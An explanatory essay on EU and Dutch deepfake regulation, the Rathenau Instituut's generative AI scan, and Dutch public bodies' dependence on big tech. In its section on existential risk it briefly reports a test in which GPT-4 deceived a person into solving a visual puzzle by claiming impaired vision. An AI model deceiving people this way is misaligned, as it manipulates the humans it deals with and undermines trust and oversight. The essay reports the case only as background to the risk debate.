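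Most deepfakes have been sexual. In 2019 the company Deeptrace Labs examined about 15,000 deepfake videos and found that 96% were pornographic, according to the European Science-Media Hub. That count is old, and it doesn't measure harm. One convincing fake just before an election could matter more than thousands that hardly anyone sees. But according to *Not Just Fake News* (2026), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the political threat has proved more complicated than many experts expected, because people use synthetic media in politics for much more than disinformation.

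Sexual deepfakes can affect politics too. In September 2026, fifteen members of the House of Representatives, from almost all parties, demanded tougher action against them in a joint manifesto. NPO Radio 1's *Vijftien Tweede Kamerleden willen dat er harder wordt opgetreden tegen deepfake-pornofilmpjes* (2026) reported that members of several parties had been victims. Some women may decide not to stand for office if they expect to be targeted by such videos.

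### One fake video and five places to intervene

Van Huijstee and colleagues identify five points at which policy can act: the technology, the creation of a deepfake, its circulation, its target and its audience. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a four-page briefing, summarises their policy options. To see what these options could achieve, suppose a man uploads a holiday photo of a former colleague to an app and receives a sexual video with her face. He posts it anonymously in a chat group, another member copies it to a large platform, and her new employer sees it.

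Policy on **technology** concerns the company that made the app. Lawmakers could ban certain tools, make developers build in labels, or classify deepfake systems as high-risk, which would require risk assessments, documentation and human oversight. They could also restrict access to the newest detection software so that forgers cannot study it, but this might shut out people with a legitimate use. Banning the app could prevent the video, unless the man found another app. A label would do little for the woman, because such a video humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

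The options at the creation stage target the man who makes the deepfake. The authors suggest clearer labelling rules with fewer exceptions, bans on particular uses, and perhaps identity checks before people upload certain kinds of material. He is unlikely to label his video voluntarily, and a criminal ban may deter him only if he thinks the police can find him. Less anonymity would also expose activists and whistle-blowers.

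**Circulation** largely determines how much damage the video does. Governments could require platforms to use detection software, label deepfakes, remove them when a victim reports them, and let the uploader appeal. It would help here to treat a report from the person depicted differently from a report by anyone else, as the briefing suggests. Platforms could also slow the spread by limiting the size of groups or how quickly users can forward material. These measures would work better on the large platform than in the private group, where nobody may report anything.

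Deepfake victims need practical help as well as rights. Van Huijstee and colleagues found that the law protects victims in principle, but that they often struggle to enforce their rights. A national advisory body could help victims get a video removed, identify the perpetrator, go to court and find psychological support. Data protection authorities could receive more resources for such cases, since a person's face is personal data.

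The audience of a deepfake video may include the employer of the woman it shows. Media literacy might make him doubt the video, and an authentication system could help him check where it came from. In a European Science-Media Hub article, Van Huijstee said she wanted media literacy education to begin in primary school, but the deepfake expert Henry Ajder warned that detailed information about the technology could also lead people to it.

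### Are rules on the technology enough?

The study gives three reasons why rules on AI alone will not be enough. Other techniques, especially 3D animation, can produce equally realistic footage. Much of the harm depends on distribution and how people respond. Lawmakers will also find deepfakes hard to define, because a video that convinces one audience may not convince another, and nobody can foresee every use of a general tool.

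The first reason is weaker for sexual deepfakes than for political ones. A foreign intelligence service can afford skilled animators, but the man in the example would probably not learn 3D animation to humiliate a colleague. Apps have made this kind of abuse cheap and easy, so a rule that makes them harder to find could prevent many cases, even if determined offenders still have alternatives. How many it would prevent is an empirical question, and a literature review with nine interviews is not enough to answer it.

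The second reason is much stronger. Once the video exists, no rule for app developers will take it off a platform or help the woman in court. Developers also share code freely online, so a ban on commercial apps cannot make the technique unavailable. Both points support the report's conclusion that governments need to combine several measures, but neither is a reason to neglect the tools.

As for the third, lawmakers have since found a definition for one narrow category, as the amended AI Act shows.

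### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act prohibits some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and imposes transparency duties on certain other systems. The version that entered into force on 1 August 2024 regulated deepfakes mainly through transparency duties. It did not ban sexual deepfake tools by name or classify deepfake systems as high-risk.

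In July 2026, the EU added a ban through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which prohibits companies from marketing AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if the provider intended the system for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Suitable measures include filters, training a model to refuse such requests, and procedures for handling reports of misuse.

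This definition avoids part of the problem that van Huijstee and colleagues described, because regulators only have to decide whether a video depicts the person in a credible, lifelike way, not whether it would fool a particular audience. It excludes cartoonish images. Courts and supervisors still have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, particularly for open-source models, which the developer cannot control after release.

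In the European Parliament's press statement *AI Act*, the MEP Michael McNamara called the result an outright ban on nudification apps. That is accurate for apps built to undress people, but a general image generator may stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Two transparency duties also apply. Providers must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the start date for this duty as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose this since 2 August. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the European Commission has issued guidelines to help companies comply,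 and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

| Point | Main options in 2021 | EU rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Built-in labels, high-risk status, prohibition of some tools | Machine-readable marking; no general high-risk status; ban on tools for non-consensual sexual material |
| Creation | Clearer labelling, fewer exceptions, bans on certain uses | Disclosure by professional users, with a lighter duty for evident art and satire; ban on using AI to make the prohibited material |
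| Circulation | Detection, labels, removal, slower sharing | Reporting procedures and, for the largest platforms, risk assessments under the DSA |
| Target | Advisory bodies, stronger data protection authorities, clearer image rights | Data protection law applies; support and image rights are mostly national matters |
| Audience | Media literacy, ways to check authenticity | Organisations must support the AI literacy of their staff, but not of the public |

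The act has an important gap in this example, because its definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The man therefore probably has no duty under the act to label his video, and the ban on use probably does not apply to him either, though it does apply to the company behind the app.

### Dutch law and a disputed bill

Dutch law fills much of this gap. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (2026), a set of written answers to a member of the House, justice minister van Weel said in April that using undressing software without consent is almost always a crime or otherwise unlawful. The authorities can use Articles 252 and 254ba of the Criminal Code against people who make, possess or spread the resulting images. Victims can also complain to the data protection authority or rely on their portrait right, which lets people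 oppose the publication of their image if they have a reasonable interest. But the minister conceded that existing European laws mostly allow action after the event.

A draft bill on the government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, would give everyone the exclusive right to permit deepfakes of themselves. This would be a "neighbouring right", which is related to copyright and normally protects performers and producers. According to the explanatory memorandum, current protection is insufficient, unclear and little known.

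In its *Consultatiereactie op "Naburig recht deepfakes van personen"* (2025), the victim-support organisation Offlimits welcomed the signal the bill sends but doubted that the new right would be effective. Hugenholtz (2026), in *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, shares the concern about deepfakes but considers intellectual property the wrong legal framework. Valk (2026), in *Het naburig deepfakerecht voorbij*, finds existing law adequate. The bill does not appear to have become law. Another right would also be of limited use to the woman in the example as long as she doesn't know who made the video.

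The more urgent problem is enforcement. On the day the European ban took effect, Welingelichte Kringen wrote in *Meldingen van AI-naaktbeelden vertienvoudigd* (2026) that reports of AI nude images had increased tenfold and that the Netherlands could not yet enforce the ban itself. Dutch supervisors first need an implementing law, expected in 2027, according to an RTL Nieuws report quoted in GeenStijl's *Uitkleedapps voor deepfakes vanaf vandaag VERBODEN, 'maar handhaving nog onmogelijk'* (2026). Until then, the European AI Office can act against large technology companies, but small app developers may have less to fear.

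### The generative AI scan

Deepfakes are one product of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or other content at a user's request. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Dutch Interior Ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut for an overview of generative AI's opportunities and risks, and of the policy options. Hamer, Kool, Hijstek, van Eeden and Das wrote the institute's *Generative AI*, published in December 2023, and van Huijstee was not a co-author.

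The Rathenau Instituut reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts and held a workshop with twelve officials from five ministries. The interviewees were mainly academics and policy advisers, among them Jeroen van den Hoven, co-author of *Evil Online*. They were suited to discussing public values, but none came from a company that develops these systems, although two professors of AI reviewed the technical chapter.

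Hamer and colleagues group the risks under three headings. The first, safety, covers privacy, discrimination and reliability. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, so it can make errors that sound plausible. Google's chatbot Bard, for instance, named a Christian Democrat minister as the lead candidate of the liberal VVD. Cloning a voice required about two minutes of recorded speech in 2021, but only a few seconds by 2023.

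Human-centredness concerns what happens to people who use the technology. Students who let a chatbot write their essays may never learn to write well enough to judge its work. People may also grow attached to a companion that is always available and never impatient, and artists may lose some originality if they start every work from a machine's draft. The report mostly raises these points as questions, which was reasonable because there was little research on real use.

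Under justice, the scan covers who benefits from generative AI and who is harmed. Developers trained their models on the work of writers and artists, often without permission, and low-paid workers reviewed shocking content to make the systems safer. The scan expresses less concern about mass unemployment, citing an International Labour Organization study that projected generative AI would take over some of the tasks in most jobs rather than whole jobs.

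Hamer and colleagues saw a threat to democracy running through all of this. Disinformation becomes cheaper, and anyone can flood a public consultation or a politician's inbox with messages that seem to come from citizens. They also worried that a few companies decide which values a widely used system follows. To strengthen society's control, they proposed five courses of action for the government:

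- make it possible to take harmful applications off the market;
- ensure that laws on matters such as data protection, copyright and competition can cope with the technology;
- invest in international AI policy, to influence companies outside Europe;
- set an ambitious agenda for responsible generative AI, including public alternatives such as the Dutch language model GPT-NL;
- encourage public debate about which uses are desirable.

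The first depends heavily on the AI Act. The authors point out that product safety rules work well with measurable limits, such as those on radiation from a phone, but that nobody has an agreed measure for an acceptable risk of discrimination. The EU has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The ban on nudification tools shows that lawmakers can move faster when they agree on a specific harm.

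### The government's response

The government published its vision on generative AI in January 2024. It wanted the technology to be safe and fair, to serve human welfare and autonomy, and to contribute to sustainability and prosperity. Its plans included closer monitoring, stronger supervision, more public knowledge and innovation in the Netherlands. The vision resembles the scan's agenda, but the similar wording does not prove that the scan influenced it, since the ministry was working on the same questions when it commissioned the scan.

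In April 2025 the government adopted a position covering only public bodies' own use of generative AI. Under a provisional policy from December 2023, central government staff were not allowed, in most circumstances, to use tools without a government contract, such as the public version of ChatGPT. The new position gives public bodies more room to use the technology if they assess the risks first and comply with the law. It meets the scan's call for every organisation to decide on what conditions it will use generative AI, but it does not provide a way to take harmful products off the market.

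### Abilities and existential risk

In 2023 Hamer and colleagues considered generative AI too unreliable for important processes such as medical diagnosis. They also reported doubts about whether a statistical system could represent concepts and causes at all. The second doubt has become harder to defend. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a proof assistant in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". The result is weaker evidence of reliability in a hospital, where a doctor cannot check every answer with a proof assistant.

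The scan also describes the dispute over existential risk. Some experts and companies fear that AI will become so capable and autonomous that it threatens humanity by pursuing goals its developers never intended. Others regard this as speculation that distracts from present problems such as bias and disinformation. The scan attributes some of these fears to examples such as a test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a visual puzzle for it by claiming to have impaired vision.

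They do not say which side is right, but most of their analysis and recommendations concern harms that were already visible. This focus suits a short study for a ministry, but it gives the government little guidance on how much effort to devote to a catastrophe that may be unlikely. They also suggest a permit system that would be useful whichever side is right. A supervisor would have to approve a system before its developer could release it.

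## Dependence on big tech and digital autonomy

Some of the companies that sell generative AI also supply the email, storage and office software that Dutch public bodies use every day. In July 2025 the Rathenau Instituut published three works on this dependence: a background study of the companies' power, a visual overview of five public sectors, and a report with options for policymakers and buyers. Van Huijstee co-wrote the study and the report. "Big tech" in these works means Apple, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

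### Autonomy, sovereignty and buying European

A public body is digitally dependent when it relies on so few digital suppliers that it loses control over its core work. Hiring an outside company does not by itself make a public body dependent. For example, a school that rents its software is not dependent if it could switch to another supplier over the summer holidays.

Digital autonomy is a public body's ability to make digital choices that follow its own public goals. In *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie* ("Setting course toward digital autonomy"), Van Eeden, Karstens and van Huijstee (2025) write that public bodies should stay in charge of their work, and that using less big tech is not an end in itself.

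Digital sovereignty usually means more than digital autonomy. Reijer Passchier, a professor at the Dutch Open University who studies digitalisation and the rule of law, defines it as central government's ability to run the systems it needs for its constitutional tasks without depending on other powers or actors. But people use the terms differently. The Rathenau Instituut's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands"), an early 2026 memo for the new cabinet, uses "digital sovereignty" to mean having a say over how digital society is organised, which is close to what the 2025 report calls autonomy.

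A ministry can have autonomy if several suppliers compete for its business and it can take its data with it when it leaves. This does not require Europe to be self-sufficient, producing everything itself from chips to AI models. Buying European does not guarantee autonomy either, because a single European supplier can lock in a ministry just as firmly as a foreign one. The legal advantage of buying European is also uncertain, because the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from companies, can apply to European firms that do business in the United States.

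### Why the companies are hard to avoid

*Achter de macht van big tech* ("Behind the power of big tech"), by van Eeden, Karstens, Stefan Roolvink and van Huijstee (2025), explains how the five companies reached their position. Its model, the stack, divides digital technology into seven layers: raw materials, chips, networks, devices, cloud services, software, and data and AI. Each layer depends on the others. Amazon has a leading position in four layers, Microsoft and Alphabet in three, and Apple and Meta in two.

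| Group | Factor | How it strengthens the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing effects | Network effects | Each new user makes a platform more useful to the others and to advertisers |
| | Scale | Serving one more customer costs very little once the software exists |
| | Learning | More users produce more data, which helps improve the service and attract more users |
| Means of power | Money | Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon bought 329 companies between 2015 and 2021 |
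| | Computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 30%, 21% and 12% of the world cloud market |
| | Data | The companies can train and improve AI with data that competitors cannot obtain |
| | Expertise | High salaries draw specialists away from other employers |
| Strategies | Integration | Companies buy competitors or expand into other layers of the stack |
| | Competitive practices | They can favour their own services or make leaving expensive |
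| | Closed data | Users struggle to move photos, messages or files to a competitor |
| | Political power | Companies lobby governments, and several have moved closer to the Trump administration |

Microsoft is an example of how the factors combine. It used its strong position in office software to expand into the cloud, invested billions in OpenAI, and used OpenAI's models for its assistant Copilot. A public body that started with Microsoft's word processor can end up relying on the company for storage and AI as well.

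*Big tech in OCW-sectoren* (de Moor, Urselmann and van Vugt, 2026), a study by the research firm Dialogic for the education ministry, reports that representatives of all five companies considered the Rathenau research biased and one-sided. They also objected that the researchers had focused on what the companies have in common and neglected their differences.

The point about differences has some merit. Van Eeden and colleagues themselves write that Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, Apple from devices, and Microsoft from software and cloud services. Network effects explain Instagram's success much better than they explain a ministry's cloud contract, where the cost of switching probably matters more. But a ministry that cannot leave Microsoft has the same problem however Apple earns its money.

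### From a convenient purchase to a loss of control

According to the July 2025 reports, a busy school or hospital has good reasons to buy big tech services, which are easy to use and come as a package. Over time, its files, habits and staff training adapt to that package, and other software may not display the files properly. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2023 that cloud customers also faced high charges for moving their data. The organisation's own technicians spend less time on the technology itself and more on configuring what the supplier delivers.

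Dependence on a supplier becomes a problem when the supplier and the public body want different things. Van Eeden and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which automatically installed Copilot for users at education and research institutions without observing the applicable privacy rules. In schools, a supplier's influence can be less visible. They cite Kerssens and Pangrazio, who argue that Google and Microsoft shape both the layout of digital classrooms and the educational principles behind them.

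They identify five signs that a public body is losing control:

- it has too little insight into how the technology works;
- its own technical knowledge declines;
- it has less control over how its systems operate, including updates and security;
- it has fewer suppliers to choose from;
- it has little room to negotiate.

Dutch schools and universities did negotiate, and their case is the best test of the last point. In 2021 the data protection authority advised them to stop working with Google because of privacy violations. Their IT cooperatives, SURF and SIVON, then bargained for the whole sector, and Google and Microsoft agreed to end unwanted data collection. After another round with Google in 2023, SURF concluded that institutions could continue to use Google's software.

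One could read this as evidence that even a small country can make a global company change its terms. Van Eeden and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that customers in a healthy market would have left, whereas these customers had to join forces just to make the companies obey the law. Both readings fit the facts, because the schools had bargaining power but gained it through years of work and remained customers of the same companies.

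Dependence also carries more sudden risks. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague probably lost access to his Microsoft email because of US sanctions against the court. The court has since chosen OpenDesk, a European open-source package whose code anyone may inspect and adapt. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world and forced hospitals to reduce their work. CrowdStrike isn't one of the five companies, so the incident illustrates the danger of many organisations using the same systems more than it illustrates the power of big tech.

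It is less clear how likely the American government is to read Dutch data. According to research cited by Van Eeden and colleagues, the government could demand data under the CLOUD Act but is unlikely to do so. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence services collect data on foreigners without an individual court order, a risk that cybersecurity expert Bert Hubert finds harder to estimate.

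### Evidence from the public sectors

The visual overview by the Rathenau Instituut (2025), *Digitale afhankelijkheid in beeld* ("Digital dependence in pictures"), collects examples from five sectors.

| Sector | Examples |
|---|---|
| Education | Teachers use Google's and Microsoft's learning environments to manage lessons, set tests and contact pupils |
| Science | Universities rely on the American cloud for research and teaching; outside researchers have limited access to the companies' AI models |
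| Healthcare | Patient records from GP practices are on Amazon's servers through the software company Calculus |
| Government | Ministries, municipalities, parliament and regulators use Microsoft's cloud services |
| News media | Young people reach the news mainly through social media and search engines; Alphabet and Meta have over half of the world's online advertising market |

These examples show that public bodies use big tech widely. They are weaker evidence that professionals have lost control, because a doctor whose records are on Amazon's servers may still make every medical decision herself. *Verantwoording Praatplaat Digitale afhankelijkheid in beeld* (2025), the Rathenau Instituut's note on its sources, acknowledges that there is little scientific work on dependence in Dutch public sectors and recent figures are scarce. The researchers relied largely on journalism and expert warnings,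 supplemented with interviews and academic studies.

De Moor and colleagues broadened the evidence somewhat in April 2026 with a study of vocational and higher education, science, culture, media and heritage that deliberately covered benefits as well as risks. Organisations in every sector used Microsoft, and many required staff to work only with Teams, OneDrive and Office. Users found big tech services reliable and easy to use, but people in every sector also saw total dependence on American companies as a danger to Dutch autonomy and cybersecurity. The study, too, used documents and interviews, and it did not examine dependence application by application, so nobody has yet measured how much control these organisations have lost.

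### Options for buyers and policymakers

Governments can limit the companies' power by law, as the EU does with the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on dominant platforms. They can also strengthen customers' position, as SURF and SIVON did. Van Eeden and colleagues consider both useful but insufficient, because public bodies may keep buying the same services. Only a third strategy, developing and buying alternatives, builds autonomy directly.

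Their options fall into four groups:

- **Buy differently.** Managers should treat IT purchases as strategic decisions, count the full costs, include autonomy among the criteria, and apply the same care to "free" services such as social media.
- **Create fair conditions for competitors.** The government should enforce European rules and promote open standards, which let products from different suppliers work together. Public bodies ask for these standards in only half of the relevant cases.
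- **Improve knowledge.** Researchers should map existing dependence and find out what prevents customers from switching.
- **Choose a route.** Parliament should decide how much autonomy it wants, what to leave to the market or to Europe, and which services need to be digital at all.

Cost and convenience are serious objections to the first group. Van Eeden and colleagues admit that European suppliers cannot yet match the complete packages that big tech offers. They advise public bodies to accept some loss of convenience and possibly higher initial costs. They expect alternatives to improve as more customers choose them, which is plausible, but they do not estimate the costs or how long the improvement would take.

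Another problem is that the first hospital to switch bears the inconvenience, while later customers benefit from the better product. This makes pooled purchasing, which the report recommends, more promising than appeals to individual buyers. But a large joint contract could create a new dominant supplier, so the report also calls for tenders designed to prevent this.

German governments have had mixed results with open-source software. The state of Schleswig-Holstein moved 30,000 civil servants' computers from Microsoft to open-source software, according to van Eeden and colleagues. Munich's earlier switch to the open-source system Linux ran into problems. The Rathenau Instituut's *Voorzie in digitale autonomie* ("Provide for digital autonomy"), a message to parliament for a debate in December 2024, attributes these problems to a lack of support for the organisations making the change. If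 that is right, a government that buys cheaper software but skimps on training may have the same problems.

### The roundtable of February 2025

On 13 February 2025, five months before the reports appeared, the House of Representatives' Committee on Digital Affairs held a roundtable on digital sovereignty in central government. The Tweede Kamer's official programme, *Digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025), lists van Huijstee as the institute's speaker. She was in the research session with Passchier and Paul Timmers, a researcher in geopolitics and technology. Later sessions included cybersecurity experts, municipalities and companies such as the Dutch cloud provider Leafcloud.

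The Rathenau Instituut's unsigned *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid* (2025) distinguishes two roles of central government. As an employer and provider of services, the government uses digital tools itself. It also guards the public interest in fields such as education, where other organisations do the work. The difference matters for policy because a minister can change a ministry's contracts, but has to influence a school's choice of software through rules, money and advice.

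The institute recommended a long-term policy strategy with regular progress reports, better conditions for alternative suppliers, investment in knowledge, and practical support for public bodies that want to switch. It also advised buyers to weigh autonomy, leave room for other suppliers, keep technical skill in-house, test an exit plan, and ask whether each digital step is worthwhile. Its main criticism was that policymakers and buyers worked too separately, so the national government's ambitions rarely affected what public bodies bought.

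Passchier (2025), in *Positon paper rondetafelgesprek Digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid*, called sovereignty an ideal that no government fully achieves, least of all a small country's. As a more limited goal, he suggested that the state might guarantee that its essential systems can run independently for a certain period, say six months, much as it keeps strategic energy reserves. He pointed to Estonia, which aims to run government services on different systems and keeps copies of its data at home and abroad.

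Passchier and the institute agreed on the need for fallback plans, European cooperation and different purchasing. One advantage of his six-month guarantee is that parliament could check whether the government had met it. The guarantee would help if an American supplier cut off its services, but it would do little about a supplier that gradually influences how teachers teach. The institute's broader approach covers this gradual influence, but it is much harder to judge when a public body has enough autonomy.

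### An invented example: a ministry buys a language model

Suppose a ministry receives thousands of letters a week and wants a language model to summarise them. This example and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the institute's purchasing advice.

The ministry first asks whether it needs the tool. Many people may be writing because a form is unclear, and then a clearer form would help more than faster summaries. If the letters are unavoidable, the ministry can try the model on old ones and measure how much time staff save, counting the time they spend checking the results.

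It then compares two bids. A big tech company would add an assistant to the ministry's existing office software for €1.0 million a year. A smaller Dutch provider would run an open model for €1.3 million a year, in line with the generative AI scan's call for public alternatives. Over five years the bids come to €5.0 million and €6.5 million, so the first looks much cheaper.

The ministry also expects the big tech company to raise its price by 20% from the third year. Leaving that company afterwards would cost €1.0 million, compared with €0.3 million for leaving the smaller provider. This brings the totals to €6.6 million for the big tech company and €6.8 million for the smaller provider. The ministry can reasonably decide that greater control is worth the extra €0.2 million. The decision would be much harder if the difference were €3 million, and the institute's advice does not set a price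 for autonomy.

To leave room for other suppliers, the ministry buys the model, the storage and the user interface in separate lots. It requires open standards so that it can replace one part without replacing the others. This takes more work than buying a package, and someone at the ministry has to make sure the parts work together.

For that, the ministry needs a few in-house specialists who can check summaries for errors, assess updates and judge a supplier's claims. Without them, it would depend on the smaller provider almost as much as on the larger one.

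Finally, the ministry tests its exit plan once a year by moving a sample of letters to another model and comparing the results. If the plan allows two days for the move but it takes three months, the ministry finds out that it cannot yet leave and still has time to do something about it.

### The April 2026 message

The Rathenau Instituut's *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie* (2026), a message for a parliamentary debate on 8 April, gives three recommendations. One is for more insight into dependence, because takeovers and moves to the American cloud regularly surprised the House. A prominent case was the proposed sale of Solvinity, which manages the DigiD login for government services, to the American firm Kyndryl. The institute asked which other takeovers and tenders were coming, and whether the existing law on screening investments was strong enough to protect digital autonomy.

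The institute also wanted the government to make better use of procurement law and strengthen it where necessary. Some experts believe the current rules leave enough room for smaller suppliers, while others fear that more inclusive criteria would soon amount to unlawfully favouring European firms. The institute did not take a side and asked the government which measures it was already using. The EU was revising its procurement directive, which could change what the rules allow.

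The objection is strongest against requiring a European supplier, since public buyers are expected under European law to treat bidders equally. It is weaker against requiring open standards, portable data and a tested way to switch suppliers, because American companies can meet these requirements too. These requirements also fit the institute's aim better, since Van Eeden and colleagues want public bodies to be independent of any supplier, whatever its nationality.

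The third recommendation concerned AI policy, where the institute found that business perspectives dominated. Ministers in the previous cabinet had commissioned two plans that took business as their starting point, the Wennink report and the AI Deltaplan, and the new coalition adopted parts of both. A parliamentary roundtable in March 2026 on making the best use of AI had a similar emphasis. The institute wanted politicians to hear from teachers, care workers, translators and experts from different disciplines too.

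Two plans and a roundtable are limited evidence of dominance, and a meeting about opportunities naturally attracts entrepreneurs. Businesses also have a legitimate case. They know which permits or power connections hold up investment, and European suppliers can only replace American ones if somebody builds them. But a company that sells translation software is not well placed to say how using it affects translators or their clients.

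Slower AI adoption is a drawback of the institute's approach. If a good system could shorten hospital waiting times, every month spent on consultations and exit tests would keep patients waiting longer. The institute replies that adoption does not automatically improve public services and can hide structural problems such as a shortage of teachers. Small trials would help to settle this in particular cases. A hospital could start with a limited contract and measure the benefit before deciding whether to tie itself to one supplier.

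The message also warned against new concentrations of power, including in European companies. If most public bodies moved to one European cloud, a single failure could still stop their work. The institute's position therefore differs somewhat from that of politicians who want "European champions" to compete with America and China. Large companies can afford the investments needed to compete, but the institute wants several full alternatives. The message does not explain how Europe could pay for several at once.

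### What the government has done

In 2022 a new policy allowed central government to use public cloud services, which made it easier to move to American suppliers. Policy has since changed direction. In January 2025 the cabinet announced it would include autonomy in a revised cloud policy, and in June the House adopted a motion calling for at least 30% of the government's cloud to be Dutch or European by 2029. The Netherlands also joined a European consortium for digital infrastructure, and in December 2025 several levels of government published a joint vision on autonomy and sovereignty.

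The coalition agreement of January 2026 took a stronger tone, stating that digital dependence had become too great and that the government must take charge. It also announced a new Dutch Digital Service. The education ministry's study, completed that April, followed the institute's recommendation to map existing dependence.

The Rathenau Instituut pointed out in its memo to the cabinet that the tax authority, customs and the benefits agency had recently decided to switch to Microsoft 365. In December 2025, the research organisation TNO reported that government use of generative AI was rising sharply, much of it on American models. In April 2026, the Rathenau Instituut still saw dependence on the United States growing in the short term, contrary to the government's own strategy.

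The 30% target would at least give parliament a way to measure progress. But autonomy depends on whether the government can leave a supplier, and the target measures only where suppliers come from. The government could reach it by moving many of its systems to one European company, and the ministries concerned might then depend on that company instead.
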